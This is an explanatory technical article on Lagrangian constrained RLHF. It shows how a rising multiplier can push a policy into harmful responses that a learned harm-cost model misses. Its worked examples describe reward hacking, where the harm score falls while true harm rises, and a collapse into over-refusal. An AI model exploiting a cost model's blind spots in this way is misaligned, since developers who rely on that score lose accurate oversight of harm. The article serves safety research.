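# How a Rising Lagrange Multiplier Pushes a Policy into the Errors of a Learned Harm-Cost Model

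## What does a Lagrange multiplier do when a language model is trained against a learned harm score?

Constrained reinforcement learning trains a language model to give helpful responses but requires the harm in those responses to stay under a limit. Developers train a second model, the cost model, on human judgements to give each response a harm score, which is higher for more harmful responses. The Lagrange multiplier λ is an adjustable weight that sets how much harm counts against helpfulness during training. It rises while the average harm score is above the limit and falls while the average is below it.

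The methods extend reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of fitting a language model to human preferences. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good example answers. They then sample pairs of responses from it, ask annotators which is better, and train a reward model on these judgments to predict a score r(x, y) for any response y to a prompt x. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm updates the language model to make high-scoring responses more probable. The model being trained is called the policy because training changes its probability distribution π over responses to each prompt.

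A reward model is only an estimate, and it is most accurate on responses like those the annotators compared. RLHF therefore penalizes the policy for departing from the reference policy π₀, a frozen copy of the starting model. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as the policy makes formerly rare responses common. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains that without this penalty, training can lead the policy to produce responses that the reward model scores incorrectly and that are no better than before.

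Ordinary RLHF would put harmlessness into the same reward as everything else. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) introduced the constrained version, and it shows the difficulty of combining them with the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One response refuses and the other sets out a plan. An annotator who has to pick the better response must weigh completeness against danger, and two annotators may well weigh them differently. Annotators agreed with each other 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when they judged the two separately, compared with 61.65% when they gave a single overall verdict.

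Training still has to combine the reward and the harm score. With a constraint, the developer states how much harm is acceptable, and the algorithm sets the weight on the harm score. The developer could instead subtract a fixed multiple of the harm score from the reward, but would have to guess the weight because both scores have arbitrary units. A weight that is too low leaves the model harmful, while one that is too high pushes it towards refusing everything, which is safe but useless. A constraint also fits the common intuition that making an already harmless response even more harmless has little value.

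### From a constraint to a moving weight

Write c(x, y) for the harm score and d for the threshold, the highest average harm score that the constraint allows. In the form that Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, use, the problem is to

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀), subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ d,

where E stands for the average over prompts and over the policy's responses to them. The Lagrangian moves the constraint into the objective:

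L(π, λ) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) − λ · (E[c(x, y)] − d), with λ ≥ 0.

For a fixed λ, this is ordinary RLHF with r − λc in place of r. The term λd does not depend on the policy, so it does not change which policy is optimal. The multiplier λ is the amount of reward needed to offset one additional unit of harm score.

Finding the right price is a search over one number. Let g(λ) be the highest value of L that any policy reaches at a given λ. Chittepu and colleagues show that the lowest point of g solves the original problem, provided that some policy stays strictly below the threshold. They also show that the slope of g is d minus the average harm score of the best policy at that λ. Walking downhill on g in steps of size η therefore gives the update

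λ ← max(0, λ + η · (average harm score − d)).

The same rule appears in *Lagrangian Methods*, a manual page for OmniSafe, a software library for constrained reinforcement learning. The search settles where the average harm score equals the threshold, or at λ = 0 if the policy meets the threshold without a penalty. Because g is convex, a higher λ never raises the best policy's average harm score, but this guarantee covers only the score.

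In practice, primal-dual training updates λ before the policy reaches its optimum. It alternates between some policy updates at the current λ and an update of λ from the latest average harm score. In an invented example, the threshold is 0, the step size is 0.1 and λ starts at 0.5. The policy can give two responses to a dangerous question: a detailed harmful answer with reward 4 and harm score +3, or a polite refusal with reward 1 and harm score −2. At the start, reward minus λ times harm score is 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 for the harmful answer and 1 + 1 = 2 for the refusal, so training favours the harmful answer.

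| Update | Average harm score | λ before | λ after | Harmful answer (4 − 3λ) | Refusal (1 + 2λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.0 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 1.90 | 2.40 |
| 2 | +0.5 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 1.75 | 2.50 |
| 3 | −1.0 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 2.05 | 2.30 |

The first batch of responses has an average harm score of +2.0, so λ rises by 0.2, which is enough to put the refusal ahead. The policy shifts, and the next batch averages +0.5. This is still over the threshold, so λ rises again, but only by 0.05. The third batch averages −1.0, so λ falls by 0.1. The refusal stays ahead, but by a smaller margin.

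The starting value and the step size both matter. OmniSafe warns that large values tend to reduce reward and small ones tend to leave the constraint violated. Dai and colleagues started λ at 1, 0.5 and 1 in their three rounds of training. They updated the logarithm of λ and divided the policy's step by 1 + λ. The basic set-up is still in use. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a 70-million-parameter model this way, with an upper limit on the multiplier and harm scores from a Safe RLHF cost model.

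### How the cost model learns where harm begins

The multiplier's update depends on whether the average harm score is above or below a fixed number, so the score needs a meaningful zero. Rankings cannot provide one because, as Liu and colleagues point out for reward models, pairwise comparisons determine only the differences between scores. Adding the same amount to every score does not change the comparisons.

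Dai and colleagues therefore collected two kinds of judgement. Annotators first labelled each response safe or harmful, where "safe" meant no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, privacy violation or self-harm. They then ranked the responses to the same prompt by harmfulness. For a pair in which y₁ is the more harmful, the cost model's training loss is

−log σ(c(y₁) − c(y₂)) − log σ(s₁ · c(y₁)) − log σ(s₂ · c(y₂)),

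where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns a number into a probability, and s is +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a safe one. The first term is the ranking loss that reward models also use. The other two are classification terms, and they penalise a harmful response with a negative score or a safe response with a positive one.

If y₁ is harmful with score +2 and y₂ is safe with score −1, the ranking term is 0.05 and the classification terms are 0.13 and 0.31. Adding 5 to both scores leaves the ranking term at 0.05, since the difference is still 3. But the safe response now scores +4 and its classification term rises to 4.02, so training pulls that score back below zero.

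The classification terms can be read as extra comparisons, with each safety label serving as a comparison between a response y and an imagined response y₀ exactly on the border between safe and harmful. Fixing the score of y₀ at 0 makes zero the boundary, and σ(c(y)) is then the predicted probability that y is more harmful than y₀, about 88% for a score of +2 and 27% for a score of −1. In the conference version of *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024) also trained a model without these terms, using only the ranking term. It ranked 69.5% of test pairs correctly but matched only 55.4% of the safety labels, little better than guessing.

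Dai and colleagues first require that no response score above zero, but they drop this requirement because it is too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning. No ordinary language model could strictly satisfy it. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) notes, in a different context, that the output layer of such a model gives every possible completion some probability above zero. A single completion with a positive score would therefore break the rule. Dai and colleagues instead limit the average score, which training can estimate from samples. They set the limit at 0 in the first round and −3 in the next two. With a limit of 0, three responses scoring −2 can offset one scoring +6.

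### Two kinds of error

The cost model makes mistakes. On test data from the three rounds, it put 95.62%, 84.54% and 85.88% of responses on the correct side of zero and ranked 74.47%, 76.07% and 74.17% of pairs correctly. In the last two rounds, it misclassified about one response in seven. The cases in those rounds were probably harder, because they used responses from models that had already had some safety training and prompts that researchers had written to break those models. The labels behind all these figures are also noisy, because the annotators often disagreed.

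The harm model can make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a harmless response with a high harm score. Training pushes the policy away from it, which loses some helpfulness, but the response itself harms nobody. A missed response is a harmful one with a low harm score. Training does not discourage it, and its low score even favours it over responses with higher scores.

Accuracy combines the two kinds of error. In the third round, Dai and colleagues counted 27,639 pairs with two safe responses, 3,688 with one safe and one harmful, and 1,973 with two harmful ones, so about 11% of the responses were harmful. On data with that mix, a classifier that called everything safe would be right about 89% of the time, which is higher than 85.88%, but it would miss every harmful response. High accuracy was harder to achieve in the first round, where roughly half the responses were harmful.

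Outside researchers have found errors of both kinds. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) report that Safe RLHF's cost model marked a plain refusal as unsafe. The refusal called the user's plan "dangerous and unethical", and they attribute the error to the model's sensitivity to such words. If they are right, the model can also mark harmful text as safe when it avoids alarming vocabulary. They also argue that the ranking terms outweigh the labels, because k responses give k(k − 1)/2 pairs but only k labels. However, in the loss as Dai and colleagues print it, each pair adds two classification terms and one ranking term, so the classification terms grow in proportion to the ranking terms. The wording examples are better evidence, though a team with a competing method chose them.

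Newer safety classifiers clearly make more misses than false alarms. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) compares the judge model Jev with human labels on 267 harmful responses. Jev passed 30 of them (11.2%) with high confidence, and never flagged a harmless response with the same confidence. Two other classifiers, Llama-Guard-3 and WildGuard, confidently missed 10.9% and 12.4%. Llama-Guard-3 also missed 15 of Jev's 30, compared with about 3 if their errors were independent. The missed responses therefore seem to share features that a policy can learn to produce.

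This is also why a cost model's accuracy on a fixed test set is a poor guide to its accuracy later in training. Suppose one in a thousand of the starting model's responses is in a harmful style that the cost model always misses. On a test set of 10,000 responses, those misses are ten errors and lower its accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. If training then makes that style 30% of the policy's output, the cost model is wrong on at least 30% of what it scores, while its accuracy on the test set stays the same.

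Ackermann and colleagues found the same kind of decay in a small artificial problem with a two-dimensional action space. The reward model matched the true reward well near the starting policy, but its accuracy fell quickly as the policy moved away, and the true reward rose for a while and then fell. Safe RLHF guards against this by collecting fresh labels on the newest model's responses between rounds, but within a round the cost model stays fixed while the policy changes.

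The multiplier responds only to the average harm score. The update does not use true harm, meaning the harm that careful human judgement would find. In the worked example, a refusal with a score of −2 and a harmful answer that the cost model mistakenly scores at −2 lower the average equally, and both gain equally when λ rises. This leaves open which of the two the policy moves towards as λ rises.

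## Why can a larger multiplier increase true harm while the harm score falls?

As λ rises, the policy moves towards the responses with the lowest harm scores. At first these are mostly safe, because the cost model scores most of the policy's responses correctly. Once the policy has dropped the responses that the model correctly scores as harmful, it can lower the average score further only by shifting among the rest, where some of the lowest scores may belong to harmful responses that the model scores as safe. The simple formula for the optimal policy at a fixed λ shows when this happens.

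### The best policy for a fixed multiplier

Take a single prompt, and write r(y) and c(y) for the reward and harm score of a response y. For a fixed λ, training tries to maximise E[r − λc] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀). Chittepu and colleagues prove that the maximum is at

π_λ(y) = π₀(y) · exp((r(y) − λ · c(y)) / β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one.

To see why, take logarithms and rearrange:

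r(y) − λ · c(y) = β · (log π_λ(y) − log π₀(y) + log Z).

Putting the right-hand side into the objective turns it, for any policy π, into

β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π_λ).

Only the second term depends on π, and its KL divergence is smallest when π equals π_λ, so π_λ is the best policy. Real training only approximates π_λ, because it uses a finite network and a limited number of steps.

Z disappears when we compare two responses a and b:

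π_λ(a) / π_λ(b) = π₀(a) / π₀(b) · exp((r(a) − r(b)) / β) · exp((λ/β) · (c(b) − c(a))).

The multiplier appears only in the last factor, as the cost pressure λ/β. (Some training code rescales the objective, which changes the pressure a given λ exerts.) If β = 1 and response a has a harm score 3 points lower than b's, raising λ by 1 multiplies the ratio of a's probability to b's by about 20. A modest increase in λ can therefore make a rare response common, and the formula doesn't account for that response's true harm.

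### How fast the score and the true harm change

When λ rises slightly, the log-probability of each response changes at the rate (average score − its own score)/β. Responses that score below the policy's current average become more common, and responses that score above it become rarer. Adding up these changes gives the effect on the average of any quantity f:

rate of change of E[f] = −Cov(f, c) / β.

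The covariance is over the current policy's responses. It is positive when f tends to be high where the harm score is high.

If f is the harm score itself, the covariance becomes a variance, and the average score falls at the rate Var(c)/β as λ rises. Chittepu and colleagues derive this result. A variance cannot be negative, so a higher λ never raises the average score. The score falls quickly while the policy still mixes high-scoring and low-scoring responses, and slowly once its responses all score about the same.

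Their experiments with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model show this slowdown. They drew 20 responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest r − λc. Raising λ from 0.27 to 0.61 lowered the average harm score from −3.89 to −4.13, but raising it from 1.7 to 17.4 lowered the score only from −4.38 to −4.52.

The next step extends their result and does not come from their paper. Let h(y) be the true harm of a response, and put h in place of f:

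rate of change of average true harm = −Cov(h, c) / β.

True harm falls while the covariance is positive and rises once it is negative. If h is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a safe one, and H is the share of harmful responses, then

Cov(h, c) = H · (1 − H) · (average score of harmful responses − average score of safe responses).

A slightly larger λ reduces true harm if the policy's current harmful responses have a higher average harm score than its safe ones, and increases true harm if their average is lower. This order can reverse as the policy's mix of responses changes.

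The same identity is already known for ordinary rewards. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show that the average of any behaviour changes with optimisation strength at a rate equal to the behaviour's covariance with the reward. They use this to study how training makes models endorse a user's false beliefs.

They also tested whether the sign is useful in practice. On roughly 30–40% of prompts that contained a false belief, reward models gave agreeing answers a higher average reward than corrections. Choosing the highest-reward answer from a growing number of samples made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others. The reward gap they measured beforehand thus predicted whether agreement would rise or fall, although they selected among samples rather than training against a cost model.

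The effect of stronger optimisation can differ from what is measured at the start. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which one group of responses has a higher average reward, but the other includes a few responses with extremely high rewards. Optimisation favours the first group at low strength but shifts to the second as it gets stronger, because exponential weights magnify the extremes. They also consider subtracting a penalty for agreement, which has the same form as λc, and warn that optimising against an imperfect agreement detector risks exploiting its errors.

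With many prompts, the effect of raising λ on true harm depends on the covariance between score and harm within each prompt, averaged over prompts, because the policy can change its answer to a dangerous question but cannot replace the question with a harmless one. A pooled correlation between score and harm is therefore misleading. Suppose half the prompts are dangerous, and the policy divides its answers to them evenly between a refusal scoring +2 and a missed response scoring +1. On the harmless prompts, every answer is safe and scores −3. The pooled covariance is +0.44, which makes the cost model seem informative, but the average covariance within prompts is −0.125, so raising λ increases true harm.

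### An example with four kinds of response

Consider a dangerous prompt to which the policy can give four kinds of response, with β = 1. The numbers are invented.

| Response | Reference share | Reward | Harm score | True harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful | 0.49 | 3 | +4 | 1 |
| Safe helpful | 0.30 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Refusal | 0.20 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Missed harmful | 0.01 | 3 | −4 | 1 |

The cost model puts 99% of the reference policy's responses on the correct side of zero. It is wrong about only one kind of response, which the reference policy gives 1% of the time.

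At λ = 1, the formula gives the missed response a weight of 0.01 · e⁷ = 10.97. The weights of the safe helpful response, the refusal and the plain harmful response are 0.30 · e³ = 6.03, 0.20 · e² = 1.48 and 0.49 · e⁻¹ = 0.18. The four add up to 18.65, so 10.97/18.65, or 58.8%, of the policy's responses are now missed ones. The same calculation at other values of λ gives the following shares and averages:

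| λ | Plain harmful | Safe helpful | Refusal | Missed harmful | Average score | True harm | Cov(h, c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.0% | 17.8% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 2.9 | 0.81 | +0.77 |
| 0.5 | 19.0% | 52.1% | 7.8% | 21.2% | −0.8 | 0.40 | +0.22 |
| 1 | 1.0% | 32.3% | 7.9% | 58.8% | −2.8 | 0.60 | −0.64 |
| 2 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 1.7% | 95.6% | −3.9 | 0.96 | −0.11 |

Between λ = 0 and λ = 0.5, the constraint works much as intended. Plain harmful responses lose most of their share, mostly to safe ones, and true harm halves. True harm reaches its minimum of about 0.395 at λ ≈ 0.56 and then rises. By λ = 2 it is higher than with no harm penalty, although the average harm score has fallen at every step.

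The harm score can fall while true harm rises because harmful responses come to score lower, on average, than safe ones. At λ = 0, harmful responses average 3.8 and safe ones −1.1. At λ = 1, nearly all the harmful responses that remain are ones the cost model misses, so they average −3.9, against −1.2 for safe responses. Between λ = 0 and λ = 2, the cost model's accuracy on the policy's output drops from 98% to 4%, although the cost model itself does not change.

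Exploitation begins well before true harm starts to rise. At λ = 0.5, missed responses already make up more than half of the harmful ones, compared with 2% at λ = 0. Total harm is still falling only because plain harmful responses are decreasing faster than missed ones are increasing.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka et al., 2026) analyses a similar case with a single reward. The starting model gives a bad output with a small probability ε, and an automatic judge overrates every bad output. The judge's average error on samples from the starting model is small because ε is small. But strong enough optimisation moves almost all of the probability to the bad outputs. If ε is 1% and the judge scores bad outputs one point above good ones, bad outputs make up half of the total when the coefficient on the judge's score is about 4.6.

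They then applied the formula to a real model. Qwen3.8-27B answered trivia questions after a user said they believed a wrong answer, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. The researchers allowed only the correct answer and the user's answer, so they could compute the optimal policy exactly. The original model was wrong on 3.1% of the questions, and the optimal policy with a coefficient of 4 was wrong on 37.7%. Because the researchers told the judge to prefer agreement, the experiment shows how common a rare error can become, but not how often cost models contain one.

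In another experiment, the researchers adjusted a judge of clinical notes using eight examples from the starting model, then trained Qwen3-4B against it. The share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8%, while the original judge's score for completeness improved.

A developer who watched only the harm score would see steady improvement in every row of the four-response example. Noticing the reversal requires a second measure of harm. Chittepu and colleagues had a second measure when they compared responses chosen at λ = 0, 0.6 and 2.0 on 1,024 prompts. A published cost model from the Safe RLHF project rated the responses at λ = 0 as very harmful and those at higher λ as much less harmful, but GPT-4o-mini's harmlessness ratings hardly changed.

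They attribute the difference to GPT-4o-mini, which seems to merge helpfulness and harmlessness into one impression of quality. Its two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the published reward and cost models. This explanation is plausible, but the same pattern could also appear if the cost models shared some errors and so missed the harm in some of the selected responses. Selecting from only 20 samples makes this less likely, because a style that makes up 1% of responses appears in only about 18% of such batches, and one that makes up 0.1% in about 2%. Human labels on the selected responses would help distinguish the two explanations.

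### When true harm keeps falling

The reversal in the example depends on the missed responses having the lowest harm score. The next table changes one feature at a time and shows true harm at each λ.

| Change to the example | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| No missed responses | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Missed responses score −1, like safe helpful ones | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
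| Missed responses score −2, like refusals | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Refusals score −5 | 0.81 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.12 |

Without missed responses, every harmful response scores higher than every safe one, and true harm falls towards zero. True harm also keeps falling if missed responses score −1. The cost model still wrongly marks them as safe, but no safe response scores higher than they do, so the covariance cannot become negative at any λ. The direction of change depends more on the order of the scores than on which side of zero they are on.

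When missed responses tie with refusals at −2, they still score lower than safe helpful ones, so true harm eventually rises as the policy abandons the helpful answers. Raising λ doesn't change the ratio of missed responses to refusals, which depends on their reference shares and rewards. Refusals start out 20 times as common, but missed responses have 3 more points of reward, which multiplies their weight by e³, also about 20. The two therefore become about equally common, and true harm approaches 0.50.

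Refusals can lower the harm score without causing harm, provided that the cost model scores them low enough. With refusals at −5, true harm falls throughout, even though missed responses still score −4. The policy becomes less helpful, however, since 63% of its responses are refusals at λ = 1 and 88% at λ = 2. False positives on refusals, like the one that Pandit and colleagues found, are therefore more serious than they first appear, because they raise the scores of refusals and make the policy less likely to choose them over missed responses.

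### Does true harm turn only once?

In the original example, true harm falls and then rises as λ increases, with one turning point. If this were always the pattern, a developer who could measure true harm could raise λ until the harm stopped falling and know they had found the best value.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, present a theorem to this effect. They study methods that select among sampled responses using a proxy reward, an imperfect stand-in for the true reward. A parameter θ sets how strongly the method favours a high proxy reward. Beyond a value of θ that they call the "hacking threshold", the true reward falls while the proxy reward keeps rising.

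Under the theorem, average true reward changes direction at most once as θ increases. The theorem applies to any bounded true reward, provided that increasing θ consistently shifts probability towards higher proxy rewards. The policy π_λ meets these conditions if the proxy reward is −c and θ is the cost pressure. Khalaf and colleagues list four possible patterns: steady improvement, steady decline, a rise followed by a fall, and a fall followed by a rise. In the four-response example, where less harm counts as more reward, true reward rises and then falls.

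However, the theorem is too general. Take four responses with proxy rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3, reference shares of 1%, 49%, 49% and 1%, and true rewards 0, 1, 0 and 1. With t = e^θ, average true reward is

(0.49t + 0.01t³) / (0.01 + 0.49t + 0.49t² + 0.01t³).

For very negative θ, this is close to 0. It rises to 0.78 at θ ≈ −1.95, falls through 0.50 at θ = 0 to 0.22 at θ ≈ 1.95, and then rises towards 1. The covariance between true and proxy reward goes from positive to negative and back, so there are two turning points.

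A multiplier cannot be negative, but positive multipliers can still reach both turning points on this path because the choice of reference policy is arbitrary. If the policy at θ = −3 becomes the reference, its shares are about 28%, 69%, 3% and 0.003%, and the turning points lie at 1.05 and 4.95.

The four responses in this version can also be read as a plain harmful answer, a helpful safe answer, a harmful answer that the cost model misses, and a refusal. Their harm scores are 0, −1, −2 and −3, and their rewards are equal. As cost pressure rises from zero, true harm first falls from 0.31 to 0.22 as the policy moves to helpful safe answers. It then climbs to 0.78 as the missed harmful answers take over, and falls towards zero as refusals replace them. A model that almost never refuses at the start could plausibly follow this path.

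The gap in the proof is in its use of a theorem by Samuel Karlin. Under this theorem, as θ varies, the average of a fixed function can change sign no more often than the function itself does. Khalaf and colleagues apply the theorem to the true reward multiplied by a term that compares each response with the current average. This product changes sign only once for each θ, but the product itself changes with θ, so the theorem does not apply.

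A version with a fixed function does hold, under a further condition on how true harm varies with the score. *Growth-Optimal E-Variables and an extension to the multivariate Csiszár-Sanov-Chernoff Theorem* (2024) states the result for families like π_λ, which weight a starting distribution exponentially. For any fixed function of the score, the average under π_λ changes sign no more often as λ varies than the function does as the score varies. Here the function is true harm minus some constant. If several responses have the same score, the function uses their average true harm, weighted by their probabilities at λ = 0.

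Suppose that true harm first falls and then rises as the score goes from highest to lowest. True harm minus any constant then changes sign at most twice, so average true harm crosses any given level at most twice as λ rises. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) uses this kind of count to define a function with at most one peak or dip. *On Normal Variance-Mean Mixtures* (2011) adds that, when the average changes sign as many times as the function, the changes come in the same order. A dip in true harm across scores therefore cannot become a peak in average true harm as λ varies.

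The original four-response example satisfies the condition. From the highest score to the lowest, its true harm is 1, 0, 0, 1, which has one dip. In the counterexample, the sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0. Subtracting one half from each value gives three sign changes, which allows a second turning point.

Selection methods other than exponential weighting may also need a stronger assumption. Khalaf and colleagues assume total positivity of order 2. *Unimodality preservation by ratios of functional series and integral transforms* (2024) explains that order r controls only functions with at most r − 1 sign changes. Order 2 therefore covers only one sign change, but a single peak or dip can produce two. This limit doesn't affect π_λ, because exponential weighting is totally positive of every order.

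Even if every prompt satisfies the condition, true harm averaged over prompts may have more than one turning point, because harm might start to rise at λ = 0.5 on one prompt and at λ = 3 on another.

A single reversal in true reward may still be common in practice. Khalaf and colleagues trained small proxy reward models on preferences generated by a larger reward model, whose scores they treated as the true reward. Where reward hacking appeared, true reward rose and then fell as they selected from more samples. In other runs, the proxy conflicted with the true reward from the start, and the best choice was to leave the reference policy unchanged.

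True reward may change direction more than once, which affects how to search for the best setting. The HedgeTune algorithm uses a sample of responses with known true rewards to search for a point where true reward stops changing with θ. The shifted counterexample has two such points, a peak of 0.78 at θ = 1.05 and a trough of 0.22 at θ = 4.95. A search that expects only one could return the trough, so measuring true harm across the whole range of λ under consideration is safer.

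## How much pressure does a given multiplier exert?

The same λ can exert strong pressure on a policy in one implementation and weak pressure in another. In the plain formulation, the cost pressure λ/β grows in proportion to λ, without limit, while the weight on the reward stays at 1/β.

### The ceiling in Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues train with a different objective, which they set out in an appendix. They charge half of the KL penalty to the reward and half to the harm score. Added up over the tokens of a response, this gives

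r̂ = r − (β/2) · log(π/π₀) and ĉ = c + (β/2) · log(π/π₀).

The policy then maximises the average of (r̂ − λĉ)/(1 + λ). The two halves of the penalty combine to (β/2) · (1 + λ) · log(π/π₀), and the division cancels the factor 1 + λ. The objective becomes

E[(r − λc)/(1 + λ)] − (β/2) · KL(π ‖ π₀).

This has the same form as the plain objective, so its optimal policy follows in the same way:

π_λ(y) = π₀(y) · exp((2/β) · (r(y) − λ · c(y))/(1 + λ)) / Z.

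The cost pressure is therefore (2/β) · λ/(1 + λ), and the weight on the reward is (2/β)/(1 + λ). They always sum to 2/β, so raising λ shifts weight from the reward to the harm score. All three rounds of Safe RLHF used β = 0.1, which makes the total 20.

| λ | Plain: reward weight | Plain: cost pressure | Safe RLHF: reward weight | Safe RLHF: cost pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 18.2 | 1.8 |
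| 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 13.3 | 6.7 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 3.3 | 16.7 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.2 | 19.8 |

In both formulations, one unit of harm offsets λ units of reward, but the policy moves a different distance from the reference policy in each. Safe RLHF behaves like the plain formulation with a KL penalty of β(1 + λ)/2, which increases as λ rises.

This complicates the paper's comparison between a moving multiplier and a fixed weight on the harm score. Dai and colleagues found that fixed weights of 5, 10 and 100 improved one objective at the expense of the other. If those runs used β = 0.1 without the division, a weight of 5 exerted a cost pressure of 50, three times what λ = 5 exerts in Safe RLHF. The ceiling on cost pressure could therefore explain part of the moving multiplier's advantage. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because fixed weights of 1 and 2 also did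 worse, and their pressures are much closer to those of the same λ in Safe RLHF.

A ceiling of 20 is too high to give much protection against exploitation. At that pressure, scoring one point lower than another response multiplies a response's relative odds by e²⁰, or about 485 million. In the four-response example, which used β = 1, the ceiling would be 2, and true harm would level off at about 0.69 as λ grows instead of approaching 1. With β = 0.1, the policy in that example would almost always produce a harmful response, whatever the value of λ.

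Dividing by 1 + λ also changes the condition under which true harm starts to rise. Differentiating the exponent with respect to λ gives

rate of change of average true harm = −(2/β) · Cov(h, r + c)/(1 + λ)².

The reward appears here because raising λ now reduces its weight. On dangerous prompts, harmful answers often earn more reward than refusals, so reducing that weight makes the harmful answers less likely. True harm can then keep falling even after harmful responses have a lower predicted cost than safe ones.

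A higher λ can also raise the average harm score, which is impossible in the plain formulation. Suppose the most helpful responses are also the least harmful, with r = −2c. The exponent is −(2/β) · c · (2 + λ)/(1 + λ), and the last factor shrinks from 2 towards 1 as λ rises. The policy therefore moves back towards the reference policy, and its average harm score goes up. This could happen on harmless prompts, where a good answer is both helpful and safe.

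These formulas are only approximate for Safe RLHF, partly because it uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that clips its objective to discourage large policy changes from a single batch. In the loss as Dai and colleagues print it, the clip does not restrain changes that lower the harm score, because the loss keeps the smaller of the clipped and unclipped terms. That choice is cautious only for a quantity to be maximised, and the harm score is to be minimised. FSRL, a software library for safe reinforcement learning, clips the reward term and leaves the cost term unclipped.

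Safe RLHF also adds a supervised loss that keeps the policy close to a set of example answers. This loss is not divided by 1 + λ, so its influence relative to the reward grows as λ rises. Its coefficient was 8 in the first round, 2 in the second and 1 in the third. The same λ therefore probably had more effect on the policy in the third round than in the first.

The ceiling applies to each round separately. The policy from one round becomes the reference policy for the next, so the exponents add. Three rounds near the ceiling could exert a combined pressure of almost 60 relative to the original model. But each round has a newly trained cost model, so a harmful response gets the full combined pressure only if every round's cost model misses it.

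### An update on the logarithm of λ

Write v for the violation, the average harm score minus the threshold. The standard update, as in OmniSafe, adds a multiple of v to λ. Dai and colleagues instead use

ln λ ← ln λ + α · λ · v,

where α is the learning rate. This is a gradient step on λv with ln λ as the variable, and it keeps λ positive. It also makes the size of the step depend on λ. Treating the updates as continuous gives dλ/dt = αvλ², and for a constant violation the solution is

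λ = λ₀ / (1 − αλ₀vt),

where λ₀ is the starting value and t counts updates. Under a persistent positive violation, the denominator reaches zero after 1/(αλ₀v) updates and λ becomes infinite. If the policy stays below the threshold, the denominator grows steadily. λ then falls ever more slowly and never reaches zero.

The next table applies both rules update by update, with α = 0.04 and λ₀ = 1.

| Updates | Safe RLHF, v = +2 | Standard, v = +2 | Safe RLHF, v = −2 | Standard, v = −2 |
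|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.62 | 1.40 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 3.96 | 1.80 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| 12 | 8.41 | 1.96 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| 14 | 61.6 | 2.12 | 0.46 | 0.00 |

In the continuous formula, λ diverges at 12.5 updates. It grows slightly more slowly under the discrete rule, but still reaches about 8,500 one update after the last row. When λ is falling, the standard rule brings it to zero at the thirteenth update, while the Safe RLHF rule leaves it at about 0.11 even after 100 updates.

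With the ceiling in place, an exploding λ mainly reduces the weight on the reward. As λ rises from 1 to 61.6, that weight falls from 10 to 0.3, while the cost pressure rises only from 10 to 19.7. In the plain formulation, a λ of 61.6 would exert a cost pressure of 616.

The slow decline may matter more for exploitation. After 12 updates below the threshold, λ = 0.50 still exerts a pressure of 6.7, and after 100 updates it is still about 2. The policy therefore keeps gaining from low harm scores long after it has met the constraint. Dai and colleagues do not test whether this leads to more missed responses.

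Their settings made the multiplier more responsive in later rounds:

| Round | Starting λ | Rate α | Starting cost pressure | Updates until λ diverges at v = +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 10 | 50 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 6.7 | 25 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.04 | 10 | 12.5 |

The last column comes from the continuous formula. A violation would rarely stay at +2 for that long, because the policy responds to the rising pressure. The paper mentions neither an upper limit on λ nor a delay before its updates begin. Training code often includes such settings even when a paper leaves them out, so the table describes the published rule and may not match the actual runs.

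*Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a later extension to models that take images, does limit λ. It uses the standard update but keeps λ below a fixed bound, because its developers found that unrestricted updates could make the model collapse. Early in training, λ quickly reached the bound and stayed there, so the developers' choice of bound set the strength of the penalty during that phase.

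### Normalising within a group of responses

In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the effect of λ depends on how much the scores vary. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt and gives each one an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

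A developer who adds a harm score can normalise it jointly with the reward or separately. Joint normalisation computes r − λc for each response and then standardises the result. Separate normalisation standardises the rewards and the harm scores separately, then subtracts λ times the standardised harm score from the standardised reward.

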